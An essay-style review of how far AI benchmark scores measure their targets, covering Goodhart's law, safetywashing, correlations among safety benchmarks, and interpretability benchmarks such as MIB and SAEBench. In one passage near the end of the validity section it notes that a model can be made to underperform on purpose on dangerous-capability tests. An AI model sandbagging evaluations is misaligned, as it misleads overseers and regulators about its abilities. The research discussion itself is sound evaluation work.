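Even if a benchmark sets the right target, perhaps not every group should work on it. The twentieth group usually adds less than the second, because several groups will find the same improvement. That group might have learned more by trying an unfashionable method or a problem that has no benchmark. None of the framework's defenders has calculated what share of groups should work on the same benchmark, and the best share probably changes as the problem matures.

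### Automated research on scored problems

Automation may make problems with a score even more attractive. Donoho expected software to take over much of the routine work on benchmarks. A program can take a published method, add a step before or after it, vary its settings and keep whatever raises the score. He predicted that this would bring only small gains and quickly exhaust each idea people supplied. People would still make the strategic choices.

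AI systems have since begun to do AI safety research. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had automated researchers work on scored alignment failures, cases where researchers can measure how far a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. A score suits this work because the system can learn immediately, without a person's judgement, whether a change helped. Speech researchers who could test their systems every hour made many small improvements, and automated researchers could do the same around the clock.

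Safety problems without a score would benefit less from automated researchers. A laboratory with a fixed budget could get many more results by assigning automated researchers to a measured failure than by paying people to investigate a vague concern, and might move its staff and money accordingly. There are signs of a similar effect in other sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nature* that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study of the problem, cites this finding.

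The shift would be worthwhile if the scored failures were the most important ones. If they were only the easiest to measure, automated researchers could reach the best possible scores within weeks, and people would still need another way to find out whether the models had become safer.

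## What makes a score evidence about the target

A score records how a model did on particular test items under a particular scoring rule. To conclude that a model with a better score is safer, or translates better, researchers have to make assumptions about how the items and the rule relate to the target. The validity premise holds only where those assumptions are true, and researchers can test many of them.

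### From a measurement to a conclusion

Psychologists have studied this problem for longer than computer scientists have, because nobody can observe intelligence or perseverance directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the psychologists' methods to benchmarks and write the reasoning as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the added assumptions and I is the inference. The measurement and the assumptions must together imply the conclusion. On this view, validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test. The same BLEU scores can support a claim about two versions of one translation system but not a claim about two systems of different designs.

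In this procedure, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which the scores would support it, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. To conclude that a model's error rate on ImageNet matches its error rate on image classification in general, they would need evidence that the test images are independent of the models, that the scores hold on other image collections, and that ImageNet fairly represents the general task. The rebuilt test sets are evidence against the second condition for error rates but not for rankings. The researchers can therefore narrow their claim to rankings, which Freiesleben and Zezulka consider enough for tracking the field's progress.

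### Content and external validity

A benchmark has content validity to the degree that its items and metric represent the whole target. ImageNet falls short because it gives each image a single label, while Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of the images have several plausible labels. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer sitting on a street, the top-5 rule counts a model's answer as correct if its five guesses are "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". It counts an error if the guesses are two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, although all five are reasonable.

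*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American school competition. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve similar problems with harder arithmetic.

External validity is the degree to which results hold on other data, related tasks or different metrics. ImageNet's rankings have considerable external validity, but the size of a model's lead is less reliable. In one study that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, experts gave each image every label that applied. With these labels, the models kept their order, but the gaps between them shrank. Some of the apparent progress may have been skill at predicting which of several good labels ImageNet had used.

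A benchmark can represent its target well and still be a poor basis for a decision. WeatherBench compares weather forecasting models using measures that meteorologists endorse. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine learning model to beat a leading physical forecasting system on several of them. But its longer-range forecasts are often blurred, because blurring is a way to hedge between possible outcomes, and the standard measures penalise missed storms too lightly. An electricity company planning its supply of wind and solar power also needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, and GraphCast does not provide that. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the connection between scores and good decisions consequential validity. They recommend that users define their own metrics, such as one that penalises overestimating sunshine more than underestimating it.

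### Convergent and discriminant validity

Researchers can also compare benchmarks with one another. Two benchmarks that measure the same target should rank models in similar orders (convergent validity), and each should agree less with benchmarks for other targets (discriminant validity). Psychologists usually compare a new test with one they have already validated, but AI researchers have few validated benchmarks, if any.

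In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each was supposed to measure. To compare the groups, they calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. They dropped eight benchmarks on which the scores were too close together or depended too much on how models formatted their answers.

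Benchmarks for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content often correlated only weakly with others in the same group, and some correlations were near or below zero. Two bias benchmarks may therefore favour different models. By contrast, knowledge and reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well across the two groups as within each group, so the scores give little reason to treat knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities of these models.

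BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, seems to be grouped with the wrong benchmarks. For example, it might ask whether Maria or John is strong when the passage says only that they go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model. By contrast, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, agreed much better with benchmarks of the same kind than with any group of capability benchmarks.

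A benchmark's scoring method can affect how it ranks models as much as the concept it tests. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models alike. When Desai and colleagues separated three scoring formats, a shared format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When they compared model-judged benchmarks with all the others, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because they use the same kind of judge, and a researcher who takes that agreement as evidence of convergent validity will be misled.

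Weak agreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is bad. A concept such as bias may have several parts, and each benchmark could accurately measure a different one. Similarly, the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs of health that need not go together.

### Whether a benchmark can measure a general ability

Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to treating benchmarks as measures of general abilities. Their title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum said to contain everything in the world. Each room holds a few examples of some category, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues see a similar mistake in how researchers used ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tests. Both contain a limited set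 of items that somebody chose, but high scores on them were treated as milestones towards general visual or linguistic ability.

The argument depends on whether researchers can define the task well enough to sample from it. In speech recognition, they can specify which recordings they care about and what counts as a correct transcript, so a test set can be a fair sample of the task. Nobody can list the situations that make up "understanding language", so researchers have no defined population to sample from, and a larger test set does not solve this problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka largely agree, and they point out that DARPA adopted common tasks to replace broad claims about intelligence with specific problems, but researchers now use benchmark scores to make broad claims again.

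Defenders can reply that they only need rankings of models, which held across several image datasets even though nobody has defined image classification exactly. Expecting these rankings to hold on the next dataset is ordinary reasoning from past cases, and it is less reliable the more the new task differs from the old ones.

A bolder reply is that general ability exists and benchmarks can detect it. Desai and colleagues found that a statistical model with one ability level per language model predicted answers to knowledge and reasoning questions about as well as a model with two. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar for language models that received the same extra training. If performance on many tasks rises and falls together, a moderate number of tasks can measure what they have in common. But these tasks are all benchmarks, with fixed questions and scoring rules. Bean and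 colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of the language-model benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The common factor in the scores may therefore be an ability to solve benchmark-like problems.

Raji and colleagues' argument is stronger against claims that a model has a general ability than against claims that one model is better than another. "Interpretability" and "robustness" are also broad terms, so the argument counts against using a single score to measure either one.

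### Three ways a target can be unclear

People sometimes mean different things by the target. One group may call a model safe if it refuses harmful requests, while another also requires it to help with harmless ones. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, so the two groups could rank the same models in nearly opposite orders. Adding test items would not settle the dispute. An organiser can publish a definition and score each part separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend, so that users can decide how much each part matters to them.

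In other cases people agree on what they mean but have no criterion to check scores against. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) repeats a common distinction between a truthful statement, which matches the world, and an honest one, which matches what the speaker believes. A scorer can often look up whether a model's statement is true, but to check whether it is honest, they would need independent evidence of what the model believes, if it believes anything. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem when they ask whether an explanation of a model is faithful to its internal computations. Translation researchers could replace BLEU because they had human ratings to compare it with, but a better definition of honesty would not supply an equivalent to those ratings.

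A target can also cover more conditions than any test set. People may agree that a model is robust if no small change to its input makes it fail, and they can easily mark each answer, but they can only test the changes that somebody has thought of. ANLI, for example, is a collection of language problems chosen because they fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues found that by 2024 scores on it had a correlation of 0.82 with models' general capability, and they suggest that it may have measured something more distinctive in earlier models. Adding more items of the same kind would make the score more precise, but it would not cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

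### Selecting on an imperfect score

Few scores track their target perfectly, so the defence needs to know how much error a competition can tolerate. A simple model gives an optimistic answer. Suppose 100 methods have normally distributed scores and normally distributed values on the target, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them is ρ, a method's value on the target is

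T = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) · E

where S is its score and E is everything about the target that the score misses, which is independent of S. The best of 100 scores is expected to be about 2.51 standard deviations above average. Since E averages zero, the winner's expected gain on the target is 2.51 times ρ.

With a correlation of 0.9, this gain is 2.26 standard deviations, nearly as much as if the organisers could measure the target itself. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.75, and the winner has about one chance in five of being worse than the average method. Attracting more entrants helps much less than improving the score's correlation with the target. With 10,000 methods instead of 100, the best score rises to about 3.85, but the gain at a correlation of 0.3 only reaches 1.16.

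The model supports the defence because, in it, any positive correlation between score and target makes the competition worthwhile, and harder competition always brings a further gain. This follows from assuming that score and target are related in the same way among the top methods as among ordinary ones. But groups competing for first place look for whatever raises the score, including flaws in the scoring.

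Suppose 99 of the methods follow the model with a correlation of 0.9, and the last one is average on the target but exploits a flaw that gives it a score of 5. The organisers will almost certainly select that method as the winner. The correlation across all 100 methods is still about 0.8, so someone who checked only that figure would think the benchmark worked well. In Church and Liberman's WordNet example, a real case of this kind, a program can score very well by inferring which links the organisers held out.

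This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Ren and colleagues quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," where "target" means the thing people aim at. They also quote an explanation of how this can happen, which is that a system optimising a score that depends on only some of the things it controls will often push the others to extremes. Word error rate, for example, ignores computing time, so a group could keep adding computation until its recogniser was too slow to use.

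Ren and colleagues list both arguments among intuitive ones they consider unreliable without measurements. Past benchmarks support their caution. Years of competition did little harm to ImageNet's rankings, but tuning may have damaged the translation metric COMET22. Goodhart's law is a reason to check the leading entries, but researchers cannot use it to identify which benchmarks have failed.

### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

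Ren and colleagues tested whether progress on safety benchmarks might reflect general progress in capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and calculated the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models. This single capability score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. They then measured its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, with every safety score oriented so that higher meant safer.

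| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting attacks that a program generates | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
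| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. For comparison, two American school tests of mathematics, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of about 0.82. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety research, which the researchers call safetywashing. Other benchmarks were negatively correlated with capability, meaning that more capable models did worse on them.

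Their analysis of calibration shows how capability can enter a score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. One common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. In a simple case where a model always has confidence c and is right a share p of the time, the score is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

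The first term measures calibration and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is 99 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident but gets a lower, and so better, score of about 0.10. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

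If a safety benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, the benchmark may fail to measure safety, or it may measure a safety property that really does improve as models become more capable. In either case, Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on other problems, because larger models will probably raise the score anyway. This advice is about where to spend effort and does not imply that the benchmark is invalid. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, because one that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

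The correlations also come from comparing different models. If researchers instead apply several methods to the same model, differences in original capability cannot explain the results, and even the Brier score may isolate calibration. Ren and colleagues doubt that a voluntary rule of this kind would last. BBQ includes some questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear ones as a measure of safety. The organiser of a common task could enforce the rule by supplying one model and requiring every group to use it.

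A later and larger comparison by Desai and colleagues supports the main finding. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held separately for models from before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts, so they cannot say how much the safety benchmarks would have in common without it.

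### How often researchers check validity

Bean and colleagues assembled 29 experts to review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and an argument that the design suited users better was enough to count. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who assessed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately.

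An earlier assessment, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), rated 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and similarly found that most did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant. The criteria also cover whether developers define the concept, explain how the task represents it and say how people should not use the score.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews about 110 studies and lists construct validity among the field's systemic problems. The reviewers chose studies whose main subject was the faults of benchmarks, so the review cannot show how common those faults are. It adds that developers can make a model underperform on purpose, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weak evidence that the model lacks them. This matters to governments because the European Union's AI Act provides for the use of benchmarks in deciding which general-purpose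 models pose systemic risks.

### What a new field must have

The evidence so far suggests five conditions that a field should meet before it relies on a common task to measure its progress.

1. Researchers have a definition of the target precise enough to settle which cases it covers, and they score its separate parts separately.
2. They have a criterion for at least a sample of cases, and can afford to keep using it.
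3. The test items represent the conditions that the conclusion is about, or researchers limit the conclusion to the conditions they tested.
4. Researchers have ruled out other explanations for a high score, such as general capability or the format of the test.
5. The score still agrees with the criterion among the leading entries after groups have competed on it.

Fields meet these conditions to different degrees. Speech researchers had an accurate criterion, and translation researchers had a less reliable one. A field without any criterion is worse off than either, because its researchers cannot tell whether the method at the top of a leaderboard is better or scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring. Ren and colleagues excluded transparency, the area of safety research closest to interpretability, from their analysis because it had no well-established benchmarks.

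## Interpretability: scoring accounts of a model's internals

In 2025 a group led by Aaron Mueller and Atticus Geiger introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a common task for mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal computations. It has shared models and data, fixed scores, a private test set and a public leaderboard, much like the earlier common tasks. But most of its models have no answer key, so its scores measure how a model's outputs change when researchers interfere with its internal computations. The transfer premise depends on whether such scores can serve the purpose that reference transcripts served in speech recognition.

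### Circuits and activation patching

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and a block that transforms the information held at each word. A circuit is a set of these components and the connections (edges) between them that researchers believe carries out a particular task.

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, nearly always does. Researchers measure how strongly it favours the right name by the logit difference, its raw score for "Mary" minus that for "John".

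Researchers use activation patching to find out which components matter. They run the model on this prompt and on a counterfactual one in which Mary gives the apple, so that the right answer is "John". They then rerun the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its value from the counterfactual run. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the model was relying on that head. They can also run the counterfactual prompt with the head's original value, which tests whether the head is enough to restore the behaviour.

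Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. Many methods therefore estimate the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

where a is the component's original output, a′ is its counterfactual output and m is the logit difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this estimate to every edge. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which helps when the slope changes along the way.

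Even exact patching can mislead when components compensate for one another. GPT-2's IOI circuit has "name mover" heads that copy the right name, and backup heads that take over if the name movers are disabled. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary patching gave the backup heads an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When they also held other components fixed to prevent compensation, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Both calculations are correct, but they measure a head's importance in different senses.

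### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

To score a circuit, MIB lets it run normally and patches everything outside it with counterfactual values. The score is the faithfulness ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit C intact, m(N) is the average for the full model, and m(∅) is the average with every component patched. Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the full model and −3 with every component patched. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.5 then has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75.

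Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 has "negative name movers", heads that lower the score of the names they attend to. If a circuit omits them, its logit difference might rise to 5.4, which gives a faithfulness of 1.4. Such a circuit is a less accurate account of the model, even though it does the task better than the model does.

According to the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), earlier evaluations often conflated performing well with behaving like the model. MIB separates them. A method ranks the components or edges, which yields a series of circuits of increasing size, and Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

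CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 at every size, while another's reproduce the model's average exactly at every size. The first method has a CPR of 1.4 and a CMD of 0.4, and the second has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, so the first is better by CPR and the second by CMD. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, suggest using CPR to find circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD to explain the full algorithm, including its undesirable behaviour.

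The two metrics conflict by definition, because CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. Yet in the shared task's results, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI with Gemma 2, a model from Google. A CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20, so the two figures in this leaderboard row must describe different circuits, and therefore different accounts of the same model. Both circuits were probably built from the same edge scores. Keeping the edges that most help the right answer pushes faithfulness far above 1, while keeping those with the largest effects in either direction keeps the circuit's performance close to the model's.

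CPR and CMD also give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people might understand. The shared task tested circuits at nine sizes from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the edges. Six of these sizes are 5 per cent or below, but that range accounts for only a twentieth of the area. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that going from 1 to 2 per cent counts no more than going from 50 to 51, by which point nearly every method has recovered the behaviour. They propose a score that gives small circuits more weight.

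### The 2025 competition

In MIB's first results, the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and methods that train an on-off switch for each edge. The scores clearly separate good methods from bad ones. On IOI, a random ranking of edges has a CMD of about 0.7, while EAP-IG's is between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the model.

Some differences in score may reflect how closely a method matches the scoring procedure. MIB scores circuits using counterfactual values. On IOI with GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used counterfactual values to find its circuit, but 0.29 when it used average values. In the one test where researchers already knew the right circuit, however, average values did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better).

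BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a shared task on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The teams could develop their methods on public data, but the organisers scored them on private test prompts and allowed two submissions a week. The results below are for IOI on GPT-2 and on Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba.

| Method | GPT-2, CMD | GPT-2, CPR | Qwen 2.5, CMD | Qwen 2.5, CPR |
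|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (baseline) | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (baseline) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Selection of stable edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Scoring of whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Philipp Mondorf's team averaged the edge scores of four existing methods and had the strongest CPR results. Yaniv Nikankin's team, which had especially strong CMD results, noticed that an edge could seem helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another, so it discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method clearly won, because the best one depended on the metric.

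The competition offers some support for the coordination premise. Mondorf's team combined methods that others had published, and Nikankin's started from EAP-IG's scores and improved the method of selecting edges from them. Entrants uploaded their circuits to a public repository, and the organisers invited a technical report from each team. This resembled the exchange of methods in DARPA's speech programme, though far fewer groups took part. The 2025 workshop accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts, according to BlackboxNLP (2025), so the field had many more researchers than the competition had entrants.

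It offers less support for the replication premise. The third team's method, which scores whole paths through the model, did very well on GPT-2 but far worse than EAP-IG on Qwen. No team submitted results for every model and task, which may reflect limited computing power. On IOI the leaders' CMD scores differ by about 0.01, and the published tables omit margins of error, so their ranking may not mean much.

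Researchers have also used MIB outside the competition. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both scores for a new method and finds it comparable to EAP and EAP-IG. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes its baseline figures from the original MIB paper but reports only CMD. Reporting only CMD is reasonable for researchers who want to explain the model, but it prevents direct comparison with methods that report only CPR.

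### Circuits that miss the model's errors

CMD rewards circuits that match the model, which seems right for scoring an explanation, but it compares averages, so a circuit can score perfectly while behaving differently on individual prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and −1, and a circuit's are 2 and 1. Both pairs average 1.5, so the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1, even though the model gets the second prompt wrong and the circuit gets it right.

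Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. They used four circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, one found by hand and three by automated methods. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with either averages over many prompts (mean ablation) or values from another prompt (resample ablation).

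| Circuit | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, resample ablation | Errors reproduced, mean | Errors reproduced, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 0.89 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 0.91 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 1.00 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, every circuit gave the model's answer on at least 97 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on fewer than half of those it got wrong. Edge Pruning's circuit was almost perfectly faithful under resample ablation but reproduced fewer than one in five of the model's errors. GPT-2 makes very few mistakes on IOI (225 in one set of 26,000 prompts), so a circuit can fail to reproduce most of them with little effect on its average score.

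The choice of ablation also changes the ranking. Edge Pruning comes last under mean ablation and first under resample ablation, judged by distance from 1. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the size of the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits by their faithfulness under resample ablation, which probably helped both methods on that test. But *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, also warns that a single faithfulness metric can reverse the order of methods when the ablation changes. It therefore reports results for several ablations and scores circuits on six separate criteria.

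Researchers can find causes for GPT-2's errors. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of an attention head and a word position to the manual circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Neither adding 63 random combinations nor tilting the circuit's output towards the wrong name helped as much. The original circuit had therefore left out computations that lead GPT-2 to particular mistakes.

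Part of the gap arises because models often get close calls wrong, and any approximation of a model is likely to change some close calls. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the edges of Meta's Llama 3.1 reproduced 80 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. Among correct answers that were as close as the errors, the circuit reproduced only 46.7 per cent. On IOI, however, the gap remained after the same adjustment.

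A program that always named the right person would match all of GPT-2's correct IOI answers and none of its errors, and we would learn nothing about GPT-2 from it. MIB makes such a failure hard to notice, because its tables cover only models with at least 75 per cent accuracy on a task. This rule excludes Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, although that case has more errors to explain. The model got about 38 per cent of the training questions wrong, and a circuit with 1 per cent of its edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of its correct answers but only 54.4 per cent of its errors.

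### Causal variables and sparse autoencoders

MIB's second track tests claims about where a model represents a causal variable, which is a step in a proposed algorithm for the task, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries 1 and the answer is 42. For 13 + 24, there is nothing to carry. If an entrant claims that certain features of the model's activations represent the carry, the organisers can copy those features from the second sum into the first. If the claim is right, the model should then answer 32, as the algorithm would without the carried 1. The score is the share of such interventions that produce the expected answer.

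Entrants must first decide what counts as a feature. The simplest choice is a neuron, a single number in the list of activations, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find cleaner units. It takes a vector of activations h and computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Vz + c

where z is a much longer list of features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise |h − ĥ|² + λΣzᵢ. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with a few active features. Nobody tells it which features to learn.

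Distributed alignment search (DAS), by contrast, is supervised. It rotates the space of activations and uses examples of successful interventions to find directions that carry the chosen variable. The same procedure learned which neurons and SAE features to include. The figures below are average scores, in per cent, across the layers of Llama 3.1.

| Variable | Neurons | SAE features | DAS | Better 2025 entry |
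|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 68 | 64 | 75 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 58 | 55 | 63 | 72 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 47 | 38 | 54 | 53 |
| Position of the right option | 66 | 58 | 77 | 81 |

DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it trains on the kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. The comparison with neurons is fairer, and it does more damage to the case for SAEs. MIB's creators concluded that SAE features were no better than neurons, and the averages support this in all twelve cases where Arad and colleagues report both. At the best layer for each method, SAE features scored higher in three of the twelve, by one point each time. This is strong evidence against the claim that SAEs split activations into the units the model uses for these variables. People may still want SAEs for discovering concepts that nobody has thought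 to look for, which this track does not test.

One team entered the second track of the 2025 competition, with two extensions of DAS. Both added non-linear functions to the training and raised scores on the city questions by roughly 8 to 12 points. Arad and colleagues warn that these gains may not reflect the model. They cite a proof of concept by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not contain. Such a method can itself learn to compute the carry from information about the two numbers, so the intervention succeeds even if the model never computes a carry. The more complex entry did about as well as the simpler one, so its extra flexibility did not noticeably raise its scores, but the scores alone cannot rule out the problem.

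One control is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In its call for papers, BlackboxNLP (2026) notes that popular methods can give plausible explanations even for such networks. The workshop's 2026 programme has a reproducibility challenge rather than a second MIB competition. Entrants take published interpretability results and test them with stronger baselines, different models or other metrics. The organisers welcome negative results, for which Recht saw no place in benchmark culture. They include Mueller and several organisers of the 2025 shared task, and the MIB leaderboard remains open, so the challenge is better seen as a supplement to the benchmark than as a rejection of it.

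### What SAEBench found

Before MIB, researchers usually compared SAEs by how accurately each one reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features are easy to compute and don't require labels, but it was unclear whether a better trade-off between them gave more useful features.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) released more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of eight designs and scored them on eight measures, including whether a feature has a describable meaning, whether features separate distinct concepts and whether people can use features to remove knowledge from a model. Gains on the usual scores did not reliably bring gains on the more practical measures. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual scores but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew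 with the size of the SAE.

A fault called feature absorption helps explain the result. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". To represent "short", it could activate both. But if the "short" feature also encodes that the word begins with S, the SAE needs only that one feature to reconstruct the activation equally well. Its score improves, but a person who reads the first feature as "begins with S" will be wrong about "short". Matryoshka SAEs learn several dictionaries of features, each contained in the next, and the smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own. General features therefore have to keep working when more specific ones are available.

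Without these additional measures, a competition on reconstruction and sparsity would have ranked a better design below worse ones. SAEBench did for SAEs roughly what the metrics competition did for machine translation, but its additional measures are a weaker standard than human ratings of translations. Many of them depend on concepts that researchers selected and labelled, and an SAE might find a real feature of the model that matches none of these. Newer benchmarks often rely on agreement with older ones. CE-Bench, listed in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers*, uses pairs of contrasting stories, and its developers report that it aligns well with existing benchmarks. Such agreement helps justify replacing a test with one that needs fewer resources, but it is weak evidence of validity unless researchers have validated the older tests.

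### Whether the field is too young for benchmarks

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2023), a survey of more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks, argues for standards. It considers the field's usual way of working largely unproductive and calls for benchmarks, among other things, to make interpretability tools useful to engineers. This complaint resembles the one Pierce made about speech recognition in 1969. The MIB benchmark is likewise meant to provide a lasting way to tell whether a new interpretability method is a real improvement.

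A field without a shared score is not neutral, because researchers then choose their own. Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced a method for finding circuits in the same paper as several new scores, and on those scores it beat attribution methods such as EAP-IG. There are good reasons for the scores. Kill measures how much patching the circuit itself lowers the model's performance, since a circuit may be able to do a task that the model normally does another way. Net subtracts the damage this patching does to other tasks. But other reasonable scores might have favoured another method. The researchers' result on CMD, where their method also beat the released circuits of a recent rival called MAttr, is more convincing because they did not design that score.

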